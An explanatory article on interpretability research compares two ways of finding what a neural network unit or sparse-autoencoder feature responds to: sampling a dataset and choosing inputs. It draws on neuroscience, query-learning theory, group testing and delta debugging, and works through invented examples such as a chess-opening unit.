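# Finding out what a neural network unit responds to: chosen inputs compared with dataset sampling

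## What it means to identify a unit, and the two ways to go about it

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks. One of their basic tasks is to find out which inputs make a single internal quantity of a network large. They can run a big collection of existing images or texts through the network and look at which ones produced the highest values, or they can make their own inputs to test a guess. The two methods require different resources and can mislead researchers in different ways.

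### Units, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applying a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, and no programmer decides what the numbers in the middle layers stand for.

A *unit* is any quantity inside a network that has one value, called its *activation*, per input or position. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a unit inside it has a separate activation at every token. Getting a single value for a whole sentence requires a rule for combining these activations. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over all the tokens, while the invented unit below uses the maximum.

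| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| The yen fell again on Tuesday. | 9 |
| The ticket cost forty dollars. | 8 |
| She paid in euros at the border. | 7 |
| The bank raised its lending rate. | 1 |
| They walked along the river. | 0 |

The unit may respond to names of currencies, which is the obvious reading, or to units of measurement in general, since yen, dollars and euros are both. Nothing in the table rules out an equally strong response to "forty kilos".

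The simplest unit is a neuron, one entry in a layer's list. In image networks, researchers usually study a channel, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. Neurons are often hard to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a direction across many neurons. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that single-meaning and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer, possibly because the most frequent or important concepts get their own neurons.

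A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations, a vector $\mathbf{x}$, as a sum of a few *features* drawn from a large set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues computed $f_i$ as a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{x}$, with negative results set to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. They learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features from 8 billion activation vectors recorded from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of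 such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Either way, we can study what activates a feature as we would for any other unit, by putting in a text and measuring the activation.

### What a full answer contains

The *selectivity* of a unit is the pattern of which inputs activate it, how strongly, and which similar inputs do not. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature is quite specific. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. In a random set of examples, the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic definite article, and a neighbouring feature was active in exactly those places. "Arabic script" is therefore an excellent description of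 the strong activations but a doubtful one of the weak ones, and it overstates how much Arabic the feature covers. Somebody who looked only at the strongest examples would learn only the first of these facts.

Physiologists sometimes compress selectivity into a number. For a neuron tested on $N$ images, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, use an index that depends on the mean response $m$ and the mean of the squared responses $s$. It is equal to

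$$\frac{1 - m^2/s}{1 - 1/N},$$

which is 0 for a neuron that fires equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that fires to a single image. The invented currency unit scores about 0.45 on its five sentences. So would a unit with the same five values in any other order, one that peaked at the river for instance. The index measures how narrow a unit is and carries no information about what it is narrow for.

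This is why researchers are interested in descriptions in words, which they treat as hypotheses that predict activations. A good description should predict which inputs activate the unit and which similar inputs don't. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests both. A language model writes some prompts that ought to activate the feature if the description is correct, and some *boundary inputs*, close in meaning, that ought not to. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description that succeeds on all of the activating prompts but only a fifth of the boundary inputs gets 0.33, where a plain average would give it 0.6. For the currency unit, "The parcel weighed a pound" is a useful boundary input, because a response to it would suggest that the unit responds to the word "pound" whatever it means, or to units of measurement generally.

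Identifying the unit in this small example involves two tasks. The first is to find inputs that activate the unit at all, and the second is to decide between rival descriptions of it once some of those inputs are known. We need to distinguish these tasks because a method can be very good at one and useless at the other.

### Sampling, choosing and intervening

*Dataset sampling* means recording a unit's activations on inputs drawn from an existing collection, not chosen for that unit. The researcher then inspects *exemplars*, usually the inputs with the highest activations. Because the researcher doesn't control what the inputs contain, several things vary at once. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit whose exemplar shows a bird on a branch, so it is unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the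 branch.

A *chosen input* is one that a person or program selects, writes, edits or optimises to learn about a unit. A picture of the branch without the bird is an example. Discussions of chosen inputs tend not to distinguish between procedures with rather different strengths.

An experimenter can fix the whole list of inputs beforehand. A tool from Liu and colleagues, for example, puts words from the model's vocabulary into a template such as "The ___" and records how one feature responds to each. In *adaptive querying*, the experimenter instead picks each new input based on the responses to earlier ones. In the same system, a language model uses the results to change the template or the surrounding words, then runs the test again. A fixed list can run in one large batch, but each adaptive query has to wait for earlier results, and a bad early guess can misdirect every later query.

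An *intervention* is a different kind of experiment, which leaves the input alone, sets or changes the unit's activation directly, and measures what happens to the output. Bricken and colleagues held the Arabic feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, to check that the feature pushed the output towards Arabic script. This gives evidence about a unit's effect on the output, which can differ from what activates the unit. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 features that had well-supported descriptions of both, and judged that the meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no established connection between them. The exact percentage is uncertain because a language model sorted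 the cases, with review by the researchers, but it would have to be much lower before an intervention could replace a test of selectivity.

### Where adaptive choice comes from

Adaptive querying comes from sensory physiology and is much older than the neural networks it is now used to study. Physiologists record from a neuron in an animal's eye, ear or brain to find out which sights or sounds make it fire. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images and found a cell that responded to oriented edges. Recording time is limited in such work, and Benda, Gollisch and colleagues (2007) write in *From response to stimulus* that recordings are more easily lost than established and almost always end sooner than one would like.

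A neuron's responses are also noisy. Kindel and colleagues analysed monkey recordings for only 270 images, each presented 20 times. They estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.851 with the firing rates averaged over those repeats. Probing can also change the neuron. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) points out that a search presents many very similar stimuli in a row as it nears its target, and a neuron becomes less sensitive to a repeated stimulus.

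Since an experiment allows so few presentations, it makes sense to choose each stimulus carefully. Physiologists had long done this by hand, turning a striped pattern until the cell fired hardest. Automated versions date from the 1970s, when an algorithm called Alopex made random changes to a stimulus, correlated them with changes in firing, and adjusted the stimulus accordingly. Later methods also present a stimulus, record the response, and analyse it to generate the next stimulus.

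Machens, in *Adaptive sampling by information maximization*, submitted in 2001, gave the idea an early formal statement. His algorithm looks for a whole distribution of test inputs about which the neuron's output carries the most information, where Alopex looks for a single best stimulus. It presents each of a batch of inputs several times and then adjusts the weight $w_i$ of each input $i$, over and over:

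$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{D_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{D_j}}, \qquad D_i = \sum_r p_i(r)\,\ln\frac{p_i(r)}{\bar{p}(r)}$$

Here $p_i(r)$ is the fraction of presentations of input $i$ that gave response $r$, $\bar{p}(r)$ is the average of that fraction over all inputs, using their current weights, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. The exponent $D_i$ is large when the distribution of an input's responses differs greatly from this average. Once the weights converge, the algorithm fits a new distribution to the weighted inputs, draws new inputs from it and repeats the process.

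On a simulated neuron driven by a varying current, 30 minutes of inputs from the fixed starting distribution gave an information rate of no more than about 300 bits per second. With adaptation, the rate levelled off at about 670 bits per second after some 20 minutes. That is a large gain, but information rate is the quantity the algorithm maximises, and it doesn't directly measure how well the experimenter understands the neuron. In another run, Machens started with currents too weak to trigger any spikes, so the algorithm had no spikes to adapt to for the first iterations. It progressed quickly after the first spike. In this run, adaptation helped a great deal with the second of the two jobs and hardly at all with the first.

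Benda and colleagues describe an auditory-neuron experiment that does only the second job. One hypothesis was that the neuron adds up the amplitudes of two tones, the other that it adds up their energies. Both predict the same response curve when either tone is played alone, so single-tone recordings could not distinguish them. The experimenters instead searched for pairs of amplitudes that produced the same firing rate, 150 spikes per second. Plotted against each other, these pairs should fall on a straight line under the amplitude hypothesis and on an ellipse under the energy hypothesis. The measured pairs fell on an ellipse.

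### From a brain to a network

Most of the physiologist's difficulties disappear in an artificial network. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Recordings have no noise and units don't fatigue, so researchers need to present an input only once. Researchers at different institutions can study exactly the same neuron, even years later. Because they can inspect all the weights, they can compute how each small change to an input would alter a unit's activation. *Activation maximisation* uses this gradient to adjust an input until it activates the unit strongly. Researchers can also silence a unit or set it to any value. A forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input, gives the activations of every unit.

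The contrast is less stark now. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes major advances over the past decade in recording brain activity at both larger and finer scales. Still, a laboratory that can run millions of images through a network overnight does not face the shortage that first made choosing inputs adaptively attractive.

The most important difference for this comparison is that one pass over a dataset serves every unit. Suppose a researcher runs a million sentences through a language model that has an SAE with 16,000 features. That is far more than a dozen well-chosen test sentences, but the pass serves all the features together, so it comes to about 62 sentences per feature. For a researcher who wants to understand only one feature, the pass still takes a million sentences. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own field, that corpus scans are efficient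 for studying many features and wasteful for a few. A chosen input also produces an activation for every unit, but it was chosen with one of them in mind and will usually be uninformative about the rest.

Even a large dataset may lack the input needed to tell what a unit responds to. For example, every image of a bird may also contain a branch, so no image would show whether the unit responds to a bird alone.

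Whether chosen inputs identify a unit more efficiently depends on what "efficiently" means. It can mean using fewer inputs, which was the right measure when a recording from a neuron would soon fail, and is the natural one for theory. It can mean using less computation, including the computation needed to produce each input. A gradient step needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one, and writing a sentence with a language model requires running that model, so a handful of chosen inputs can take more computation than thousands of sampled ones. It can also mean getting a better description from the same number of inputs or the same amount of computation, which requires deciding how to score descriptions and on which inputs. The answer may differ between these measures, and between one unit and a whole dictionary of units.

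## How many inputs each approach needs in principle

The simplest way to compare the two approaches is to count the inputs each one needs, which we can do exactly in a small invented case. Suppose a unit in a language model is active on texts that name a chess opening, such as the Sicilian Defence. Naming an opening is property A, and discussing chess is property B. In the dataset, 1 text in 10,000 has A, and 99% of those texts also have B. Another 9 in 10,000 discuss chess without naming an opening. The unit may respond to A, to B, only to the two together, or to either of them.

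| The unit responds to | Name and chess | Name alone | Chess alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| the name | active | active | inactive |
| chess | active | inactive | active |
| both together | active | inactive | inactive |
| either | active | active | active |

All four hypotheses predict activity on a text with both properties, so such texts don't distinguish between them. Texts that are about chess but don't name an opening occur about once in 1,100 and rule out two of the four. The remaining two differ only on texts that name an opening but aren't about chess. One text in 10,000 names an opening, and 1% of those aren't about chess, which makes one in a million. The chance of drawing $N$ texts without seeing one is $(1-10^{-6})^N$, which falls to 5% at about three million. By then the researcher has seen about 300 texts that name an opening, and about 297 of them are also about chess.

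Someone who has thought of the four hypotheses can instead test them with two sentences. "We had lunch at a café called the Sicilian Defence" uses the name outside chess, and "She lost a rook and offered a draw" is about chess without the name. Each hypothesis predicts a different pair of responses, so these two inputs are enough to distinguish the four.

This takes far fewer inputs, but it works only if the experimenter already has the right hypothesis on the list and the inputs isolate the properties cleanly. The first sentence also mentions lunch and a café, either of which might affect the unit, so a careful experimenter would write several versions of each sentence. Even with fifty versions of each, the total would be tiny compared with three million.

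### What sampling can and cannot establish

Researchers study this difference in the theory of learning from queries. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) defines a *membership query* as a question in which the learner picks any input and learns whether it belongs to an unknown set. Here the set contains the inputs that activate the unit, so testing a chosen input is a membership query. Dataset sampling corresponds to the alternative, in which a source draws inputs at random and labels each one. Angluin also anticipates the problem with the café, noting that a system might have difficulty generating a complete X-ray image with exactly the features being queried.

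For random inputs, she measures a description's error as the probability that an input is in the described set or the true set but not both. By this measure, "the name" and "both together" differ by one in a million. A researcher who only wants to predict the unit's activity on more texts from the same dataset can treat them as the same description and does not need the three million texts. The difference matters if the model will receive other kinds of text, or if the aim is to understand what the unit computes.

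The measure is very easy to score well on when a unit is rarely active. If a description is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of texts, the probability that it agrees with the unit on all $N$ random texts is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Agreement on 300 random texts is therefore enough for 95% confidence that a description is wrong on at most 1% of texts. But if the chess unit responds to the name, the description "never active" is right on 99.99% of texts and would pass this test about 97% of the time.

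It would be natural to blame all this on randomness, but the real trouble is that the properties are rare and occur together. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, study functions that depend on at most $d$ out of $n$ yes-or-no properties, which are known as *juntas*. They include a standard argument about random inputs in which each property is present or absent on the toss of a fair coin. After $m$ such inputs, the probability that some set of $d$ properties has not yet appeared in all its combinations is at most

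$$\binom{n}{d}\,2^d\,\left(1-2^{-d}\right)^m.$$

For pairs among 20 properties, this falls below 5% at $m = 34$. So 34 texts, each written to a random recipe chosen without regard to the unit, would very probably include the name without chess, chess without the name, and every other combination of every pair. The experimenter needs to control which properties go into each text, but doesn't need to choose texts based on the unit's earlier responses. The hard part is writing a natural text that follows a recipe like "an opening, no chess, a date, no question mark" for all 20 properties at once.

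### Choosing the most informative input

When there are many hypotheses, an experimenter can calculate in advance how useful each possible input is likely to be. The usual quantity is *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Let $p(h)$ be the current probability of hypothesis $h$. The uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

$$H(p) = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h),$$

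and the expected gain from input $x$ is

$$G(x) = H(p) - \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,H(p_{x,y}),$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers and $p_{x,y}$ gives the probabilities of the hypotheses after the answer $y$. If every hypothesis makes a definite yes-or-no prediction, this simplifies. Let $q$ be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict activity. Then

$$G(x) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

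which is largest, at one bit, when $q$ is one half.

If the four hypotheses about the chess unit are equally likely, there are two bits of uncertainty. A text with both properties has $q=1$ and a gain of zero. The café sentence and the rook sentence each have a gain of one bit. A random text from the dataset has almost no gain. For example, after a text about chess alone has left two equally likely hypotheses, the average gain from a random text is one-millionth of a bit.

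Now suppose the exemplars make chess the most likely hypothesis, with probability 0.6, against 0.2 for both together and 0.1 each for the name and for either. The café sentence has $q=0.2$ and an expected gain of 0.72 bits. The rook sentence has $q=0.7$ and a gain of 0.88, so it should go first. The order makes no practical difference here, because both sentences are needed for certainty anyway. The calculation is useful when the list is long. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, finding the answer takes ten tests if each input halves the remaining list, but about 500 on average if each input rules out one hypothesis.

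This differs from the information that Machens maximised in his simulated neuron. His quantity relates inputs to outputs and involves no hypotheses. He notes that for a system without noise, it is largest when all outputs are equally frequent. An artificial network has no noise, so his criterion would favour a set of texts that spreads the unit's activations evenly over their range. Those texts could all contain both chess and an opening, in which case they would not rule out any of the four hypotheses.

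Expected information gain is also limited because it covers only the hypotheses on the list. If the unit actually responds to any capitalised name containing "Defence", and that hypothesis is not on the list, the calculation will still give sensible-looking numbers for every input but never lead to a test of "the Ministry of Defence". Narrow first guesses therefore limit even a perfect rule for choosing inputs, and they are a danger when a language-model agent makes the choice.

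### Searching for one token

So far the experimenter has known what sort of input activates the unit. Suppose instead that the unit responds to exactly one token in a vocabulary of 256,000, with no partial response to any other, and the experimenter has no clue which token it is. Trying tokens one by one takes 128,000 tries on average. Adaptive querying is no better, because the unit doesn't respond until the search succeeds, so the experimenter learns nothing about which of the remaining tokens to try next.

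Angluin proves the worst case by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet chosen the target and answers "no" to each query as long as some candidate remains. Each query then removes at most one candidate, so finding a target among the $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits requires $2^n-1$ queries, or 262,143 when $n$ is 18. Expected information gain leads to the same conclusion. Identifying one token in 256,000 takes about 18 bits, and the best available first test gains less than one ten-thousandth of a bit on average. Machens's algorithm had the same difficulty before its simulated neuron produced a spike.

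Sampling ordinary text may even be faster here. A text of 1,000 tokens tests all of them in one input, and the unit's activation at each token shows which one activated it. If the token makes up 1 in 256,000 tokens of the dataset, the search takes about 256 such texts on average, or about 25,600 if the token is a hundred times rarer. An experimenter could also fill texts with vocabulary tokens that haven't come up yet. These texts would be chosen inputs only in the weakest sense, because their tokens come from a fixed list and don't depend on the unit's responses.

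A graded response greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. Suppose the vocabulary falls into 500 groups of 512 related tokens, and the unit responds weakly to every token in the group that contains its target. The experimenter tries one token from each group until the unit responds, which takes about 250 tries, and then searches that group, which takes about 256 more. The total is about 500, compared with 128,000 without a graded response. The saving comes from adaptation, because the weak response determines which group to search.

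The weak response has to be visible, though. A sparse autoencoder sets negative sums to zero, so a token that raises a feature's sum from −5 to −1 leaves the activation at zero. A researcher with access to the network can read the sum before this cut-off, and may be able to use changes in it to choose the next input even while the activation stays at zero.

### Many candidates in one input

An experimenter can also put many candidates into a single input. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the American army mix blood samples from many recruits and test the mixture for syphilis. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, while a positive one means that at least one of them has the disease.

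To find one responsive token, the experimenter puts half the vocabulary into an input. If the unit is active, the token is in that half, and if not, it is in the other. The experimenter then splits the half that contains the token and repeats the test until one token is left. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, 18 tests are enough, since $2^{18}$ is just over 256,000. No procedure with yes-or-no answers can do much better. Aldridge and colleagues show that the probability of finding a single target among $n$ candidates after $T$ tests is at most $2^T/n$. This bound is about 51% for 17 tests and 0.4% for ten.

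If the unit responds to five unrelated tokens, there are more possibilities to separate, and by the same bound at least 83 tests are needed to guarantee finding them all. Repeated halving finds all five in at most 96 tests. It starts with one test of the whole vocabulary, then uses up to 18 tests to find each token and one more after each to check whether any others remain.

Pooling doesn't need adaptive choice either. If each token is numbered in binary with 18 digits, the first input can contain every token whose first digit is 1, the second every token whose second digit is 1, and so on. The unit's response to each input gives one digit of the responsive token's number, and all 18 inputs can run in one batch. With several responsive tokens, a fixed design that must always identify them correctly needs considerably more tests than an adaptive one. Aldridge and colleagues show that much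 of this gap closes if a small probability of error is acceptable and the responsive items are few enough.

One reason to be wary of the figure of 18 is that the candidates may interfere with each other. A unit that responds to a token in a normal sentence may not respond to it in a list of 128,000 unconnected tokens. Averaging the activation over the input would make this worse, because one strong response among so many zeros would barely raise the average. Dorfman's scheme has the same weakness, since a large volume of healthy blood could dilute the signs of infection until the test misses them.

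The other reason is the amount of computation. The first of the halving search's 18 inputs contains about 128,000 tokens, the second 64,000, and so on, for a total of about 256,000. Testing tokens one at a time processes 128,000 on average. Halving therefore reduces the number of inputs by a factor of about 7,000 but roughly doubles the number of tokens the model has to process. Dorfman's method saved money because a test on mixed blood costs the same as a test on one person's. A language model's computation grows with the length of the text, so comparing approaches by tokens can give a very different result from comparing them by inputs.

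### Working back from one activating input

An experimenter who already has an input that activates the unit doesn't need to search for one. Suppose the input is a text with 20 identifiable properties, such as its subject, its language, certain names and its punctuation, and the experimenter wants to know which of them are needed to activate the unit. Removing them one at a time takes 20 tests. The experimenter puts a property back if the unit stops activating without it, and otherwise leaves it out as unnecessary.

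Removing the properties in blocks can be quicker. If the unit needs exactly one of the 20, the experimenter can remove ten, see whether the activity stops, and keep halving the group that contains the needed property, which narrows the search to ten, five, three, two and then one in five tests. If the unit needs several properties together, the problem is a form of group testing in which the needed properties correspond to the infected recruits and a test is positive when removing the block stops the activity. Halving then takes at most six tests per needed property, five to find it and one to check whether there are others. It therefore takes fewer tests than one-at-a-time removal for up to three needed properties (18 tests) and may take more for four (24). Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no adaptive procedure improves on individual testing once the share of positive items reaches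 about 37%, which here means eight of the 20.

Software engineers have a well-known algorithm for the same task. When a long input crashes a program, they want the short part that is responsible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, describe the standard procedure, *ddmin*:

1. Split the input into two blocks, and test each block alone. If one still causes the crash, discard everything else and start again with that block.
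2. Otherwise, remove each block in turn and test what remains. If the crash persists, leave that block out.
3. When neither step makes progress, halve the size of the blocks and repeat, until the blocks contain single elements.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single remaining element would stop the crash. Slides by Zeller, a computer scientist who works on debugging, give the number of tests for $n$ elements as $\log_2 n$ at best and $n^2+3n$ at worst. For 20 properties, that is about 4 to 460 tests. The halving method above avoids the bad cases because it relies on the assumption that the unit needs all of a fixed set of properties and that nothing else in the text suppresses it. ddmin has to check more because it works without this assumption.

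In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ddmin uses 30 tests to remove a single line from an eight-line program. The tests on large blocks all fail because each block contains something necessary for the crash. Trying single lines in order would have reached the same result in 12 tests, five to find the removable line and seven to check the others.

An improved version chooses its blocks by probability. It gives each element $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being necessary, sorts the elements from least to most likely, and removes the first $s$ of them, where $s$ maximises the expected number of elements removed:

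$$E(s) = s\prod_{i=1}^{s}(1-p_i).$$

With 20 properties, the best block has nine or ten of them if each is 10% likely to be necessary, and three or four if each is 25% likely. When a removal fails, the probabilities of the elements in that block go up, so the next block comes from elements that the algorithm hasn't tried yet. The blocks get smaller only after every remaining element has been tried. Zhang and colleagues found that the probabilities rise so regularly that simple counters can replace them, and their simplified version performed as well on 76 benchmarks. So the gain came from a good schedule of block sizes and from skipping wasteful tests, and hardly at all from detailed inference about each element. Both fast versions lose the guarantee of a 1-minimal result.

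### Why removal misses alternatives

All of these procedures go wrong on a unit that responds to either of two properties. For example, a text might name the Sicilian Defence and also discuss chess. If the experimenter removes the name first, the unit stays active because of the discussion. Removing the discussion then silences the unit, so the experimenter concludes that it responds to discussion of chess. Removing the two in the opposite order leads to the conclusion that it responds to the name. If the experimenter instead restores each property before removing the next, neither removal has any effect, so neither property seems to matter.

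The same problem occurs in the eight-line program. The line that crashes needs a variable's value, which either of two earlier lines can supply. Line 5 sets the variable to 3, and line 7 calculates it using five other lines. ddmin happens to remove line 5 first, after which line 7 and the lines it depends on can no longer be removed, so the algorithm stops with seven lines. Removing line 7 first would apparently have led to a two-line program, and both results are 1-minimal.

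Angluin considers targets that are a list of alternatives, each a combination of properties that must all be present, such as "an opening, or a rook and a bishop". The learner can find one alternative by deleting properties from an activating input. To find another, it needs a new activating input that matches none of the alternatives found so far. In Angluin's framework, the learner gets this input from an *equivalence query*, in which it proposes a complete description and receives either confirmation or a counterexample. With $m$ alternatives and $n$ properties, her algorithm needs at most $m+1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ membership queries. For two alternatives among 20 properties, that is at most 3 equivalence queries and 40 membership queries.

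She also proves that the counterexamples are essential. A unit might respond to 20 properties arranged in ten pairs, activating whenever both members of any pair are present. It might also respond to one unknown combination that contains a single member of each pair. There are 1,024 such combinations, and each query can rule out at most one. Although the unit is otherwise easy to activate, finding this combination is as exhaustive as the single-token search, and without counterexamples it takes at least 1,023 queries in the worst case.

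Nobody can supply a researcher with perfect counterexamples, but Angluin shows that random samples can replace them. The researcher runs dataset texts through the model and looks for one on which the unit and the description disagree. Dataset sampling suits this task better than chosen inputs because it can find activating inputs that nobody thought of. The number of texts needed depends on which alternative the researcher found by removal. If the current description is "the name", finding a counterexample, a text about chess that doesn't contain the name, takes about 1,100 texts on average. If the description is "chess", the counterexample is a text that contains the name but isn't about chess, and finding one takes a million texts on average.

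An experimenter who already suspects both properties needs far fewer tests. Testing each property alone in an otherwise neutral text reveals a unit that responds to either one, and removing each property from the full text reveals a unit that needs both. Twenty properties require 40 such tests. These would still miss a unit that responds to A and C together or to B and D together, if the starting text contained all four.

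The results on juntas cover any such combination, provided that the response depends on at most $d$ properties. Bshouty and Costa prove that a list of inputs fixed in advance must grow at least in proportion to $2^d\log n$, because it has to cover every possible set of $d$ properties. An adaptive procedure that makes random choices and accepts a small chance of error needs only about $d\log n + 2^d$. It can first locate the relevant properties, using about $\log n$ queries for each, and then try all $2^d$ combinations of them. With 1,000 candidate properties of which five matter, and base-2 logarithms, the expressions come to about 320 and 80. The theory leaves constant factors open, so only the comparison between these figures is meaningful. A deterministic procedure that must always be right needs at least about $2^d\log n$ queries even if it adapts, because the unit might respond to only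 one combination of the relevant properties.

### What a gradient adds

The counts so far assume that a test returns one value, the unit's activation. In an artificial network, a backward pass also gives the gradient, the rate at which the activation would change with each number in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Computing the gradient for that image takes one forward and one backward pass, while estimating it from activations alone would take 150,529 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each version with a single number slightly changed.

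Text has no small changes, since a token is either there or not. But a language model turns each token into a vector before doing anything else, and the gradient with respect to that vector gives an estimate for every possible replacement at once. If $\mathbf{e}_u$ is the vector of the current token, $\mathbf{e}_v$ that of a replacement, and $\mathbf{g}$ the gradient at that position, the activation changes by roughly

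$$(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_u)\cdot\mathbf{g}.$$

One backward pass can rank 256,000 candidates that the experimenter would otherwise have to try separately. The ranking is approximate, because the estimate behind it is accurate for small changes and swapping a token is a large change, so the experimenter still has to test the top candidates directly.

A gradient takes little compute and gives graded information, but only where small changes to the input affect the activation. If the activation is zero because the sum beneath it is well below the cut-off, its gradient is zero in every direction, although the gradient of the sum may still be useful. Like removal, a gradient can also miss alternative triggers. If a unit's activation is already at its ceiling because of chess, slightly strengthening or weakening the mention of an opening doesn't change the activation, so the gradient for the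 opening is zero even though the opening's name alone would activate the unit.

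## Collecting examples from a dataset

Removing properties from a text and following a gradient both work best once the researcher has an input that activates the unit. Researchers usually find their first activating inputs by sampling a dataset, and then tend to describe the unit from those same examples. Sampling is generally good at finding activating inputs, but most of its failures come from relying on them to decide what the unit responds to.

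### From a corpus to a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical version of the procedure for SAE features. They first took 10 million tokens of text from RedPajama-v2, a public collection similar to the training data of the first Llama model. They ran the text through a language model in pieces of 256 tokens and recorded the features' activations. An SAE with 131,000 features produces 1.3 trillion activations on 10 million tokens, which is too many to store practically. But fewer than 60 features are active on a typical token, so at most 600 million of the activations are non-zero. Keeping only each feature's highest activations would save more space, but looking at the weaker ones later would mean running the text through the model again.

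For each feature, they then selected 40 examples of 32 tokens each and showed them to a second language model, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. This model wrote a short description of the feature. Finally, a language model received the description and a mixture of other texts, and had to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

Descriptions of a unit need to be tested on new texts, because a description can fit the examples it was written from by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing and testing descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens in each. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence. It rates correct predictions on unseen active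 and inactive texts as moderate evidence, and for a stronger rating it requires inactive texts that are hard to tell from active ones.

### Choosing the exemplars

The simplest way to choose examples is to take the inputs with the highest activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that the features are sparse, which suggests that each one responds to a single pattern. If each feature always responded to a single pattern, any inputs that activate it would work equally well as examples.

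Suppose a feature is active on 5,000 of 10 million tokens, and 5% of these activations, all weak ones, come from a second meaning. The 40 highest activations are the top 0.8%, so they contain no example of the second meaning. A random sample of 40 from the 5,000 has an 87% chance ($1-0.95^{40}$) of including at least one. The researcher can also divide the activations into bands by strength and sample from each. Taking four from each of ten bands of 500 activations gives a sample very close to a random one, which has four per band on average.

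Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on over 500 features. The table gives median scores for three tests. In the first, a language model judges whether marked tokens fit the description. In the second, it judges whether whole texts do. The third uses a smaller model to rank texts by their similarity to the description.

| Source of the description | Marked tokens | Whole texts | Similarity |
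|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating texts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and banded samples score almost the same, as expected from the arithmetic. Both score higher than the highest activations on two tests and lower on the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. With the highest activations, for example, the middle half of the features score between 0.62 and 0.82 on whole texts. The activating texts in the tests also came equally from all ten bands, which favours descriptions of the full range.

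For individual features, choosing between the strongest examples and a sample from the full range can matter a lot. One feature's strongest examples are about buffers, things that separate or protect, and a description written from them was right for 74% of whole texts. A sample from the full range also included "buff" and "Buffy", the name in a television series, and the resulting description was right for 93%. The feature seems to respond to the spelling at least as much as the idea. Another feature responds to food, often leftovers. The description written from its strongest examples captured this well enough to score 89%. Given a sample from the full range, the language model wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession, and that description scored 54%.

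Either rule can fail badly, so it is sensible to show both kinds of example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with up to ten of the highest activations and five from each quarter of the range. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compromise differently in *FADE*, saving the 1,000 highest activations and drawing 15 of them at random. These 15 come from the full range if a feature has 1,000 activations, but from only the top 1% if it has 100,000. *Circuit Insights* also notes that Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of many features, does not document its procedure in detail, so it is hard to know which of these problems its descriptions have.

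Showing more exemplars helps only a little. Paulo and colleagues found that going from 10 to 40 raised the whole-text score from 0.71 to 0.74, and that 60 gave 0.73. Puri and colleagues also found small gains between 5 and 50 exemplars. If every exemplar has the same two properties, as in the chess example, adding more of them doesn't show which property the unit responds to.

A researcher can learn more from each exemplar by shortening it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that deletes tokens from a text as long as at least half of the original activation remains. The method finds more relevant texts than the plain rule but also more irrelevant ones, perhaps because a shortened text has lost some of the context the unit needs. It also goes beyond sampling, since each shortened text is a chosen input that the researcher has to run through the model.

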